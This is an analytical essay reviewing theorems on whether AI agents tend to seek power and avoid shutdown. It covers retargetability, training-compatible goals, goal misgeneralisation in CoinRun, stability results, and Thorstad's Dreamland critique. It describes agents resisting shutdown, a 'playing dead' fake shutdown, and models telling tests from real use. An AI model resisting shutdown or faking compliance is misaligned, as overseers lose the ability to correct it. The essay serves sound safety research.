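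The ratio also strengthens the older results about optimal policies. In the fork with eight states, the agent can stay forever in the terminal state or in any of three others. The 2021 theorem guarantees only that avoiding the terminal state is optimal for a patient agent under at least half of the reward functions in each orbit. Turner and Tadepalli raise this bound to three quarters, which is consistent with the figure of 24% for entering the terminal state under uniform rewards. They add that dying immediately is optimal for Pac-Man under perhaps only one reward function in a million. The size of such a ratio depends on how finely the modeller divides the world into states.

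### Good and bad ways of choosing an ending

The table applies six rules to the Pac-Man junction, where the three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Each column covers two of the six arrangements, and each entry is the chance that the player chooses the ghost.

| Rule | Ghost worth 10 | Ghost worth 5 | Ghost worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best ending | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick the worst ending | 0 | 0 | 1 |
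| Boltzmann choice | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |
| Satisficing, threshold 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Pick an ending at random | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Always pick the ghost | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under Boltzmann choice, the probability of an ending is proportional to e raised to the power of its value, so the agent is much more likely to choose better endings but sometimes chooses worse ones. A satisficer picks at random among the endings that are good enough, here those worth at least 3. It is equally likely to choose the ghost or the fruit in four of the six arrangements, which don't count because they are ties. In the other two, it is more likely to choose the fruit.

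In every row except the last, the chance of choosing the ghost averages 1/3. These rules depend only on what each ending is worth, so each ending has the same average chance over a whole orbit, and the two fruits together have twice the ghost's chance. The result doesn't depend on rationality, since a player who always picks the worst ending survives for as many goals as one who always picks the best. The stubborn rule in the last row is not retargetable, because rearranging the values never changes what it does.

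Turner and Tadepalli prove this for any rule whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. If B contains n copies of A, and the swaps leave the full list of options unchanged, the rule favours B over A by at least n to 1. The new theorem still requires copies, so it also fails to cover the player who gets the fruit they aim for only 60% of the time, because that player has no copy of a certain death among their options.

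The general result matters for proposals to make AI safer by having it optimise less hard, such as Jessica Taylor's quantiliser, which picks at random from the top few per cent of options instead of choosing the best one. The proof covers quantilisers that start from a uniform distribution over outcomes. For other starting distributions the result is only a conjecture, which requires every option in B to be at least as likely at the start as any option in A. A quantiliser whose starting distribution came from human behaviour, in which drastic plans are rare, would fall outside both the proof and the conjecture. The result therefore counts against quantilising over all possible outcomes, but not necessarily against quantilising over the things people tend to do.

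### Five first moves

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of deadly traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game was notoriously hard for learning algorithms because points are so rare. The player starts on a platform at the top of a ladder and has five actions. The player can move left or right along the platform, climb down the ladder, jump, or press up, which does nothing.

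Turner and Tadepalli begin by asking how often the agent's first move is something other than down. Suppose the reward function assigns a separate reward to each first action and the agent picks the action with the highest reward. Whenever down is best, swapping its reward with that of any of the other four actions makes that action best, so the procedure is 4-fold retargetable and the ratio is at least 4 to 1. An agent that picks its first action at random avoids down with probability 4/5, whatever the rewards are. An agent that always goes down is another example of the stubborn rule.

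The more interesting case is an agent that has to learn the rewards. It gets 100 trials. In each, it usually takes the action with the highest estimated reward, but with a small probability ε it tries one of the others. This is called ε-greedy exploration. Each time it tries an action, it replaces its estimate with the reward it received, and after the last trial it settles on the action with the highest estimate. If one action is strictly best, the agent ends up with it with a probability of at least

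1 − (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰

The proof relies on this probability being close to 1 to show that the learner is 4-fold retargetable, like the agent that knows the rewards from the start. That is reasonable for ε = 0.1, where the bound is 92%, but for ε = 0.001 the bound is only 2.5%. If an agent with ε = 0.001 also begins with very low estimates for every action except down, then in about nine runs out of ten it never explores and ends up going down under almost any reward function, which makes it barely retargetable.

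### Steering wheels and destinations

Now suppose that every first move except down kills the player. The count above implies that most reward functions lead the agent to make another move and die, whereas the theorems about optimal policies imply that most reward functions make it optimal to go down and survive.

The two predictions concern different goals. Suppose going down leaves 20 endings within reach, while the other four actions all lead to the same death. Down is best for one goal in five if the reward function assigns a number to each action, but for 20 goals in 21 if it assigns a number to each ending. Moving rewards between endings can't make an agent jump to its death to reach one of the 20, since jumping doesn't lead to any of them.

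A procedure can therefore be retargetable over actions, over outcomes, or over both, and anyone applying the theorem has to say which. This distinction explains why random choice is among the rules that tend to keep Pac-Man alive. The rule in the table picks an ending at random and then goes there, whereas a player who pressed random buttons would soon be caught by a ghost. Turner and Tadepalli compare the difference to that between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

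They consider retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over outcomes, and also less useful, because people usually want an agent to bring about a result, not make a particular movement.

### Staying in the first room or leaving it

The main test case is whether the player has left the first room after 1,000 steps. The first planner to consider searches every possible sequence of moves and picks one that ends on the screen with the highest reward. Nobody could run it, since there are about 10⁶⁹⁹ sequences, but it is easy to analyse. Some final screens can appear only if the player has left the room. If these outnumber all other reachable screens n to one, at least n times as many goals make the planner leave as make it stay.

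Turner and Tadepalli prove this step, including for players who leave and come back. They treat a screen that a player could reach either way as a "stay" screen, which can only make the estimate too low. They don't count the screens, but argue that n must be very large because outside the first room there are more places to be and more combinations of points and items to display.

Such goals assign an unrelated number to every screen and would look like random noise to a person. A designer would be more likely to reward items, for instance with 5 points for a sword and 2 for a key. The reward function then has only four numbers, one for each kind of item. A player who stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing. A player who leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. Swapping the key's value with each of the other three gives a proven ratio of at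 least 3 to 1 in favour of leaving. This ratio is much smaller than the one for arbitrary screens, although the game and the planner are the same, because the reward function has fewer values to permute.

The argument is less formal for real agents, which have to learn. DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, scored zero in published experiments on this game. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never reached even the first key. Every other item lies beyond a door that needs a key, so DQN never received a reward for an item. Changing the items' rewards would therefore have left its training signal at zero and its behaviour the same. For this choice, DQN is another rule that isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and it stays in the room under every reward function of this kind.

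Next they imagine an algorithm that can explore three more rooms, where there is a sword. They reason that if it stays, it must value the key more than the sword, so swapping the two values would make it go and get the sword. But they also say the player can finish with both items. If all items have positive values, a key and a sword together are always worth more than the key alone, so an agent that picks the best inventory it knows how to get will go and get the sword even if the values aren't swapped. The agent leaves because having more items is better, and counting goals adds little to that explanation. The count would matter if some items had negative value, because an agent could then prefer to have only the first key.

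The last algorithm, Go-Explore, solved the game in 2021 and is good at remembering how to return to places it has found. Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be highly retargetable because it can discover most of the available inventories, but they did not run it with permuted rewards. A direct test of the theory would be to train the algorithm under several arrangements of the item values and check whether its final inventory changes with them.

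Even for a good explorer, the theorem's claim about every orbit is false if the reward functions include one that makes every item worth 0 and the learner stays in the room when it gets no reward. Permuting the values changes nothing, so the learner stays under every permutation. The paper's analysis of learning algorithms excludes this reward function.

### Are better algorithms more retargetable?

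The contrast between DQN and Go-Explore leads Turner and Tadepalli to a broader hypothesis, which they label as speculation. Impressive algorithms are often impressive because people can direct them toward many different results, so as algorithms improve they should become more retargetable, and their tendencies should become stronger. For example, if an agent is rewarded only for being at the starting point of Montezuma's Revenge, any reasonable algorithm will learn to stay put. If the reward is moved to the end of the game, a weak algorithm never finds it and may do much the same as before, while a strong one learns to play the game through.

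They apply the same reasoning to shutdown. They think the reinforcement learning agents of 2022 failed to resist being switched off because training couldn't produce such complicated behaviour, not because their rewards gave them no incentive to resist. They predict that once training can produce that behaviour, most settings of the reward function will produce agents that seek power.

The hypothesis is plausible for exploration, since an agent can't follow a reward to a place it never finds, but finding the place isn't sufficient. A designer could build an agent that maps the whole temple but has a fixed rule never to end a run outside the first room. It would explore better than DQN but, like DQN, couldn't be retargeted out of the room by changing its rewards. Whether progress in AI makes systems more retargetable towards dangerous outcomes depends on whether developers build in such restrictions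 and whether the restrictions hold.

Retargetability also gives designers control. If 1,000 reward functions lead an agent out of the room for every one that keeps it inside, a designer who knows which is which can choose the one that keeps it inside. Thorstad makes this objection to power-seeking theorems in general. The theorems assume almost nothing about designers, so by themselves they show at most that designers need to use some judgement. Showing that the right reward function is hard to find requires a separate argument.

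For highly capable agents, the prediction needs a further assumption, because such an agent might pursue goals represented inside its own network, and these may not match the reward function. Turner and Tadepalli suppose that different rewards would instil different internal goals, much as rewiring a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. Behaviour would then still depend on the reward, though indirectly. The theorem requires only that permuting the reward changes what the trained agent does, so the agent need not want reward. But the prediction depends heavily on Turner and Tadepalli's supposition. Thorstad doubts that the counting argument applies to an agent that can think about the reasons for and against being shut down, since the argument relies on rewards attached directly to states, with shutdown as just one of them.

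### What changes when optimality goes

The new theorem covers many agents that the old one didn't, including satisficers, error-prone agents and learners that explore enough. But to apply it, someone has to show that the particular procedure is retargetable. This takes a few lines of proof for a rule written as a formula. For a neural network trained on a large task, nobody can write down the probability of each possible policy, so the evidence has to come from retraining with different rewards.

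A conjecture in the paper would reduce this work. Turner and Tadepalli expect that a procedure that gets closer to a retargetable one the longer it runs will show the same tendency after some finite time. Value iteration, which computes an optimal policy by repeated updating, would then tend to produce power-seeking policies even if stopped early. But the conjecture doesn't limit how long that finite time is. For a learner that has to find one action in 10^(10^10) by chance, it could be far longer than the age of the universe.

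The conclusion is still a count of settings, not a probability for any one agent. In an online exchange with Elstner, a critic argued that the theorems show only that someone who selected agents from the whole ensemble would find power-seeking ones, not that a given agent will probably seek power. To turn the count into a probability, we need to know how likely designers are to use each setting.

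Counts of this kind also don't always add up to a ranking. Suppose a procedure has three settings, which are permutations of one another, and chooses among plans X, Y and Z with these probabilities:

| Setting | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 |
| 2 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 3/6 |
| 3 | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |

Plan X is more likely than plan Y in two of three settings, Y is more likely than plan Z in two of three, and Z is more likely than X in two of three. Each comparison is a valid "most" claim with a ratio of 2 to 1, but no plan is more likely than both of the others in most settings.

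Finally, the agent no longer has to be optimal, but power is still defined by what an optimal policy could achieve. Turner and Tadepalli say that a trained policy seeks power when its actions lead to states with high average optimal value. The theorem itself shows only that the agent tends to end up in the larger set of outcomes. Calling this power-seeking relies on the idea that states with high average optimal value usually leave more outcomes within reach.

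The two can differ, as they do for the agent that can't find two of the three right-hand endings in the world with five endings. Swapping the reward of the one right-hand ending it knows with that of either left-hand ending sends the agent left, so its procedure is 2-fold retargetable towards the left branch. But the right branch has the higher average optimal value, so by the paper's definition this retargetable agent tends to move away from power.

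Krakovna and Kramar use the theorem in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They restate the definition for vectors that give each state a reward, and still require the permuted vectors to stay within the allowed set. This set contains only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training, so the count no longer includes every reward function a designer might have written.

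## A shutdown choice that training never covered

A count over every possible reward function doesn't account for training, which designers use to make some goals more likely than others. A robot rewarded for delivering parts, for example, is unlikely to have learned to smash them. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar leave out the goals that training rules out. They want to show that power-seeking is probable, meaning that trained agents are likely to have an incentive for it, and predictive, meaning that the incentive helps us forecast what they will do in new situations.

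### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar divide states into those the agent visited in training and those it didn't. A goal is training-compatible if, in every visited state, the trained agent's action is optimal for that goal. Such a goal can assign any reward to the unvisited states.

Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "get to the right end" are both training-compatible, because in training an agent could not do one without the other.

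*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, suggests how little the coin itself mattered. An agent trained this way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Even that small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The training-compatible set contains much stranger goals than these two, such as reaching the coin in levels like those in training and reaching the nearest monster in all others.

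### Nine rooms and an off switch

Suppose a robot that trained in one building starts work in another and can't get back to the first. From the lobby, one action switches it off with certainty, and the others lead to nine rooms, where it can stay forever. Because the robot has never been in any of these places, a training-compatible goal can give them any rewards. Krakovna and Kramar assume only that no reward is negative.

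In their model, the robot receives the reward for Off once, when it enters that state, but receives the reward for a room at every step it spends there. To compare the two, they use V, the expected discounted number of visits to a recurrent state, which is a state the agent can keep returning to. V is defined like the visit distributions behind POWER, except that counting starts at the next step, so a visit at that step counts as 1 and a visit one step later counts as γ.

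| Recurrent state | V, γ = 0.5 | V, γ = 0.9 | V, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step away, agent can stay | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| One step away, agent is there every other step | 1.33 | 5.26 | 50.3 |
| Ten steps away, agent can stay | 0.004 | 3.87 | 91.4 |
| Thirty steps away, agent can stay | almost 0 | 0.47 | 74.7 |

When V is above 1, the same reward is worth more in that room than in Off. Suppose a goal gives Off a reward of 8 and each room a reward of 0.5. With γ = 0.9, staying in a room is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the robot switches itself off. If the rewards of Off and the third room are swapped, Off gives 0.5 once and staying in the third room is worth 8 × 10 = 80, so the robot goes there instead.

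The same thing happens for any goal that makes shutdown optimal. If Off is better than a room with a visit count above 1, Off's reward must be larger than the room's. After the swap, the room has the larger reward, and the agent receives it more than once.

Each of the nine rooms provides such a swap, and each swap produces a different goal because it moves Off's old reward to a different room. The swaps don't change any rewards in the first building, so the new goals still fit the training. By the retargetability theorem, goals that make the robot avoid shutdown outnumber goals that make it shut down by at least nine to one. With n such rooms, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals counted make the robot avoid shutdown, which is 90% for n = 9. A higher γ can raise n, since a room 30 steps away qualifies at γ = 0.99 but not at γ = 0.9.

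The bound is exact for a goal under which only one of the ten places is worth anything, because the robot then shuts down only if that place is Off. As in Montezuma's Revenge, the proof has to exclude goals under which every place the robot can reach is worth 0.

### A reward that comes only once

In the models of Turner and colleagues, an agent in a terminal state keeps receiving that state's reward at every step. If the agent received it only once, shutdown would be optimal for far fewer goals. Suppose Off and the nine rooms have independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with γ = 0.9. If the agent receives Off's reward at every step, shutdown is optimal for one goal in ten. If it receives the reward once, shutdown is optimal only when Off's reward is at least ten times that of the best room, which happens for one goal in ten billion.

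Giving the reward for Off only once also extends the result to worlds with loops, which the earlier theorems often couldn't handle. Suppose the robot's only alternative to Off is to walk back and forth between two rooms, and the three places have rewards of 10, 6 and 0 in some order. If Off gives its reward at every step, a patient robot shuts down in four of the six arrangements, because the loop yields only the average of its two rooms' rewards per step. If Off gives its reward once and γ = 0.9, the robot shuts down in none of the six.

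The right version depends on the goal. If the robot's goal is to save electricity, it still achieves that goal while it is off, so Off should keep giving reward. If its goal is to deliver parts, it can achieve nothing more after shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar apply the single reward to all goals, including ones like saving electricity.

The sign of the rewards now matters too. When every state, including Off, gives its reward at every step forever, adding 5 to all rewards changes no decision, because it raises the value of every policy equally. When Off gives its reward only once, the same addition favours staying on. Subtracting from all rewards can instead make switching off optimal. If every state gives a reward of −1 per visit and γ = 0.9, the total reward is −1 for switching off and −10 for staying on. Swapping rewards between states doesn't change this, because they are all equal. The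 assumption of non-negative rewards excludes such goals, though designers often give an agent a small negative reward per step to make it finish quickly.

### Optimal for the goal it learned

The agent no longer has to do what the designer's reward function would recommend in the new building. It must still learn some goal, which Krakovna and Kramar represent as a reward function, and act optimally for that goal. Their proof therefore still assumes optimality, although Clark describes it as moving the idealisation "from optimality to training-compatibility". They define the algorithm to return an optimal policy, and the swap argument uses that policy in the lobby.

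The lottery-ticket problem therefore returns. Suppose eight of the nine rooms have locks whose codes the robot doesn't know. Some policy enters the right codes, so all nine rooms still count in the theorem. But the robot only knows how to enter the open room, so the swap argument guarantees only that it avoids shutdown for at least half of the goals.

Training may not produce optimal behaviour either. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When they placed the cheese at random within a small region around the corner, the mouse still used location as a guide, until the region became quite large. Reaching the corner was now an imperfect substitute for reaching the cheese, and a perfectly trained mouse would have gone to the cheese. The training-compatible set therefore leaves out the goal of reaching the corner, even though that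 goal describes the real mouse rather well.

They also found that the part of their CoinRun agent that chose actions had learned a different goal from the part that estimated future reward. A single reward function may still fit the agent's actions, but it need not match anything the network represents.

Finally, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent can't reach any training state from the new one. Their proof also seems to need an assumption they don't list, that the agent can't reach the new state from any training state. Suppose a door in the first building had led to the nine rooms. A robot whose goal gave a reward of 8 per step in the third room would have gone through that door during training. The robot didn't, so that goal doesn't fit its behaviour, and a swap that produces it leaves the training-compatible set. This problem doesn't arise in CoinRun, because a player in one level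 can't enter another level where the coin is somewhere else.

### The albino snake

Krakovna and Kramar turn a share of goals into a probability by assuming that training picks uniformly from the training-compatible set. If rewards can be any non-negative number, no uniform distribution exists. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, suggests fixing this by capping and rounding the rewards, but rejects the assumption of uniform selection itself.

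Someone who comes across an unattended pet albino snake could steal it, kill it, use it to scare children, or walk away. Nearly everyone would walk away, even if they had never been in this situation, because they have learned not to steal. If goals are instead drawn uniformly at random, each goal that favours walking away is matched by an equally likely goal that favours theft. The chance of walking away is then at most one half, and it falls with every further option. Thorstad argues that current AI systems are more like people, because they learn features such as "theft" and "snake" and apply them to new cases.

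Experiments with small agents are also evidence against assuming that goals are drawn uniformly. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, spread the coins in CoinRun over the last 20% of each training level, and found that the agent then went for coins anywhere in a level. If its goal had been drawn uniformly, we could not have predicted from those training levels what it would do in the other 80%. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it picked the gem 89% of the time. Their agents also made the same kind of mistake when retrained with different random seeds, whereas goals drawn uniformly would have differed from one run to the next.

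These results don't show that generalisation is safe, because the standard CoinRun agent also generalised consistently, but to the wrong goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad replies that such examples come from very simple systems, and that the range of mistakes narrows as systems train on broader data.

Krakovna and Kramar have a good reply, because their conclusion can hold even when some goals are much more likely than others. Suppose training makes each goal that favours shutdown up to k times as likely as any of its swapped versions. The same counting argument then gives a probability of at least n/(n + k) that the agent avoids shutdown. With nine rooms (n = 9), this lower bound is 90% for k = 1 and still 50% for k = 9. CoinRun illustrates the point without any counting. Its two obvious goals, getting to the coin and getting to the end of the level, can require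 the agent to go to different places, but an agent that is switched off can't achieve either.

The reply fails if training strongly favours accepting shutdown. With k = 100 the guarantee drops to about 8%, and a system that has learned to respect people's requests in thousands of other situations might well have a k that large. But Thorstad concedes that current training may include little experience of shutdown requests or catastrophic risks, and approves of adding more. The remaining dispute is whether a system that has learned to follow other requests will also follow a request to switch off. The theorem can't settle this because it assumes the new states have nothing in common with the old ones.

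### Staying safe after a small change

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, consider an agent that already accepts shutdown and moves to a setting only slightly different from the one its designers tested it in. They choose a set of safe states that the agent can't leave once it is inside. The set could be a single Off state, or something stricter, such as being off without having created any helpers elsewhere.

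A policy is ε-optimal if, from every state, its value is less than ε below the optimal value. A world is (N, ε)-safe if every ε-optimal policy reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average, wherever it starts. For example, suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 for every step it is on and 0 once it is off, with γ = 0.9. For ε = 0.5, its policy has to press the off switch with a probability of at least 63% at each step, so it shuts down in at most about 1.6 steps on average. This world is therefore (2, 0.5)-safe. As in this example, the definition requires a reward function whose near-optimal policies all shut down. Gunter and colleagues point out that an agent that switches off at the first opportunity is fairly safe but not very useful. Their framework also allows agents that work first and shut down later.

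To measure how similar two worlds are, they use a bisimulation metric. Two states are close if each action earns similar rewards in both and leads to states that are themselves close:

d(s, s′) = max over a of [c_R · |R(s, a) − R′(s′, a)| + c_T · W(P(s, a), P′(s′, a))]

Here P(s, a) gives the probabilities of the next states. W, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far one must move probability between states to turn one set of probabilities into the other, with d itself giving the distance between states. The weights c_R and c_T add up to 1. The distance between two whole worlds is the largest distance from any state in either world to its nearest counterpart in the other.

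The paper's Theorem 5.7 covers agents that are nearly optimal for a known reward function. For every (N, ε)-safe world there is a distance δ such that any world closer than δ to it is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe, provided that no unsafe state in the new world lies within √δ of a safe one. The guarantee for the new world requires policies to be closer to optimal and allows them one more step on average to shut down.

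### Playing dead

The proviso about unsafe states excludes a trick that Gunter and colleagues call "playing dead". Suppose a delivery robot earns 5 for a parcel and then loses 1 for every further step it is on, so it delivers the parcel and switches itself off. Then suppose Off is replaced with a standby state in which the robot can listen for calls. At each step, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a call comes and the robot wakes up at the depot with a new parcel. Someone who watches the robot for a hundred steps will probably think it is off, and the metric also puts standby and Off very close together, even though the robot always wakes up again from standby.

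In the formal version, every action that used to lead to Off leads to standby instead, so no policy can reach Off, including the nearly optimal ones. This proves that the theorem needs its proviso, but it doesn't show an agent choosing a fake shutdown over a real one. If both were available, an exactly optimal agent would choose standby, because Off is worth nothing and standby is worth slightly more. A nearly optimal agent could choose either.

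Even when the theorem applies, its guarantee is modest. An agent counts as safe if it resists shutdown for a while and gives in later, possibly after doing harm. A robot that always resists being switched off also counts as safe, with N equal to one million, if its battery has a one-in-a-million chance of failing permanently at each step. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and add that δ may be too small to cover any change that matters in practice. They also concede that the result doesn't address goal misgeneralisation. To apply the theorem, we have to know the reward function for which the agent is nearly optimal, and CoinRun's designers would have named the wrong one.

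### Fixed policies and language models

A second theorem in the same paper assumes neither a reward function nor an optimal policy. It applies to a fixed policy, such as a trained language model. Each state combines the model's embedding of an input, which is the list of numbers that represents the input in one of the model's layers, with facts about the world that the model can't observe. The actions are the pieces of text the model can produce. Safety is now the probability that the model eventually reaches a safe state, which testers can estimate by running the model many times in a closed test environment.

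Gunter and colleagues prove that a small change in the inputs or in the world's responses can make this probability jump up but not down. For sufficiently small changes, the loss of safety per unit of change is less than

(1/(1 − λ)) · (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) · (number of safe states)

where λ is a number below 1 that is larger when the agent tends to take longer to finish. With one safe state, the limit is 6 for λ = 0.5, 110 for λ = 0.9 and 10,100 for λ = 0.99. A change of size 0.0001 could therefore lower the probability of shutdown by at most about one percentage point when λ = 0.9. When λ = 0.99, the limit is above 100 percentage points and guarantees nothing. The measure of change also multiplies shifts in the embeddings by the number of states, so even slight rewording can count as a large change for a model with many possible inputs.

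This theorem doesn't need the uniform draw, because testers observe the policy directly instead of guessing its goal. But it requires the inputs in use to stay close to those in testing, which Gunter and colleagues expect to become harder as models improve. A more capable model is better at distinguishing tests from real use, so its embeddings of the two will lie further apart. Developers can at least measure that distance and see whether it is growing.

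## The Dreamland problem: when counting goals misleads

In the power-seeking theorems, most goals favor avoiding shutdown because an agent that is switched off has only one state available. In Thorstad's Dreamland problem, designers replace the single shutdown state of the eight-state fork with a large network of states. The agent can move between any two of them in one step, or stay where it is, but it can never leave the network. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

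Dreamland needs only three states to reverse the result. One matches the entrance of a room in the fork, and the other two match the room's upper and lower states, so Dreamland contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The proposition that favoured the right room over the left therefore also implies that entering Dreamland tends to be optimal compared with going left or right, at every discount rate.

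For example, suppose a very patient agent has a goal that rewards only one state. The original fork has eight such goals. One favours the terminal state, two favour the left room and two favour the right room. The other three reward the start or an entrance, where the agent can't stay, so they make no difference in the long run. With a three-state Dreamland, there are ten such goals. Three favour Dreamland, and two still favour each room.

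If every state has an independent uniform reward, the shares for a very patient agent are as follows.

| States in Dreamland | Entering is optimal | Going right is optimal | Going left is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary shutdown) | 24% | 47% | 29% |
| 3 | 49% | 32% | 19% |
| 10 | 76% | 15% | 8% |
| 100 | 97% | 2% | 1% |

### Easily fixed, or a poor guide

If defenders of the theorems accept that most agents in Thorstad's example would enter Dreamland, then the danger is easy to remove, because designers only have to build a Dreamland and teach their agents about it. Thorstad argued in an earlier paper that a case for existential risk must identify threats without such easy fixes. An agent that goes straight to Dreamland would do no useful work, but the theorems were supposed to support a worry about dangerous agents.

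Alternatively, defenders can say that a sophisticated agent would notice that counting sheep in one state is much like counting sheep in another, and would value all these states about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but the answer abandons the method of counting states. If an agent treats a hundred dream states much as it would treat one shutdown state, we learn little about its attitude to shutdown from a model that represents shutdown as a single state.

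The percentages change completely if each goal gives every state in Dreamland the same reward, drawn in the same way as the reward for a state outside it. Entering Dreamland is then optimal for 24% of goals, whether it has one state or a million. If goals can also add a bonus of up to 0.01 for particular dream states, the share rises by at most one percentage point.

A defender might reply that goals depend on what an agent does while it is on, such as curing a disease or making paperclips, and hardly ever on how it counts sheep. That is a fair description of most goals people would recognise, but it is a judgement about what goals are like, and the theorems were attractive partly because they seemed not to need one. Splitting Off into twenty states raised the same difficulty, but that split changed only the description, whereas the extra states in Dreamland are real and the agent can choose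 among them.

### Values the agent could have had

Thorstad's other argument doesn't depend on adding states. Take the original fork and list its states in this order: Off, the start, the left entrance, the two other left states, the right entrance, the two other right states. Thorstad's agent values them at

(3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1)

It therefore switches itself off. Swapping the values of Off and the last state gives (1, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 3), and an agent with those values goes right. Swapping Off's value with that of one of the left states instead gives (2, 0, 0, 3, 2, 0, 1, 1), and the agent goes left.

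These eight values have 1,680 arrangements. A very patient agent would prefer one of the rooms under 1,210 of them and shutdown under 321, with ties under the other 149. So the claim about "most" goals holds by nearly four to one. Yet Thorstad's agent switches itself off every time, because it acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. Thorstad calls the count "motivationally inert" for this reason.

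The count might still matter if a slightly different design or training environment could easily have given the agent one of the 1,210 arrangements instead. Thorstad replies with a human example. Faced with an old lady who needs help crossing the street, Thorstad values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers on paper doesn't show that Thorstad nearly became a person who robs old ladies. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 raises the share of arrangements that favour a crime to 18 of 24, but it doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit one.

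Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They compare an orbit to an electorate in which each reward function has one vote, and they concede in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some reward functions in an orbit than others. The theorems still hold, because they are only about the number of votes, but a majority of votes does not necessarily mean a high probability.

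Thorstad's example is also a little unfair as a test of counting goals, because we know the agent's values from the outset and so have no need to count. It is harder to predict what an agent will do when we don't know its values, and then we need some way to spread our expectations over the possibilities.

### Rewards for states, shapes and coordinates

To count possible goals, we first have to say what can be rewarded. Turner took up this problem after proving the theorems. In a large world, people reward features they can observe, such as dots eaten in Pac-Man or touchdowns scored in football, rather than writing a separate reward for each state. Most rearrangements of such a reward over states are goals that no designer would write.

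Turner illustrates the difference with a small map on which the agent can end up in two places on the left or three on the right. The only shape on the left is a triangle, while the right has a circle and a star. If every place has its own independent reward, going right is better for three goals in five. If goals can reward only the shape the agent stands on, going right is better under at least two thirds of the arrangements, because two of the three shapes are on the right.

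The tendency became stronger here, but a different choice of features can remove it. If the only features are "alive" and "dead", the count is even, although Turner notes that a count over states in the same world might favour survival by a thousand to one.

When the features are coordinates, goals may not tend to favour either path. Suppose the left path leads to (−1, −1), the right path leads to (1, 1), and a goal assigns one weight to each coordinate. An agent goes right if both weights are positive and left if both are negative. Exchanging two negative weights leaves both negative, so every goal in that orbit favours going left. Every goal in an orbit with two positive weights favours going right, so no claim about "most" goals holds in either direction. If the choice is instead between (0, 1) and (1, 0), exchanging the weights reverses the preference, and the usual argument works again.

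Turner's general condition is that the swaps must turn plausible goals into other plausible goals. Consider an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II and is rewarded with a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If any weight is positive, the agent should learn to gather that resource, which requires it to survive. If all the weights are negative, it should learn to throw its resources away. The behavior we should expect therefore depends on which weights a designer might choose, which Turner admitted is clear without a theorem.

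### Rewards for whole histories

The largest differences appear when goals can reward an entire history. Suppose a control program sends a robot eleven commands, each either A or B. If the first command is A, the robot stays on, and each of the other ten commands sends it to one of two rooms. If the first command is B, the robot switches off for good, and the other ten commands have no effect. The table assumes that every item in the left-hand column has an independent reward from the same distribution and that the program picks the best.

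| What a goal can reward | Ways to stay on | Ways to be off | Share of goals that favour staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the robot is on | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Where the robot ends up | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| The sequence of places | 1,024 | 1 | 1,024/1,025 |
| The sequence of places and commands | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1/2 |

The robot and its options are the same in every row. Someone could choose the third row to argue that machines resist shutdown, or the first or last row to cast doubt on that claim. The last row raises the earlier objection about a log of past actions on a smaller scale, because a goal can prefer one list of ignored commands to another.

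In Turner's more general version of this comparison, instrumental convergence is strong for goals about sequences of observations, moderate for goals about states, and absent for goals about sequences that include the agent's own actions. It is reasonable to set aside the last row of the table, because few people would give a machine a goal about ignored commands. But the strongest result in the table depends on goals that assign unrelated rewards to 1,025 sequences of places, which are hardly more natural.

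Once goals can reward whole histories, any behaviour is optimal for some goal, because we can assign 1 to the history that the behaviour produces and 0 to every other. Some critics conclude that we learn nothing about an agent's behaviour by assuming that it maximises expected utility. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, replies that the argument shows only that coherence alone never makes a behaviour impossible, and that some behaviours may still be far more likely than others. The group adds that coherence concerns an agent's preferences and beliefs as well as its behaviour, so inventing a goal that fits what an agent did doesn't show that the agent has that goal. Both points are sound, but we need a distribution over goals to say which behaviours are likely, and the table shows how much the answer depends on the distribution we choose.

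### Random desires

Two philosophers have studied instrumental convergence without counting over orbits. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. Its desires assign a number to each way the world might go. Gallow draws these numbers independently, from distributions that are symmetric around the same average. Each way the world might go includes what the agent does, so an agent that loves calculating digits of pi may dislike interrupting its work to seize more computers, even if they would help later.

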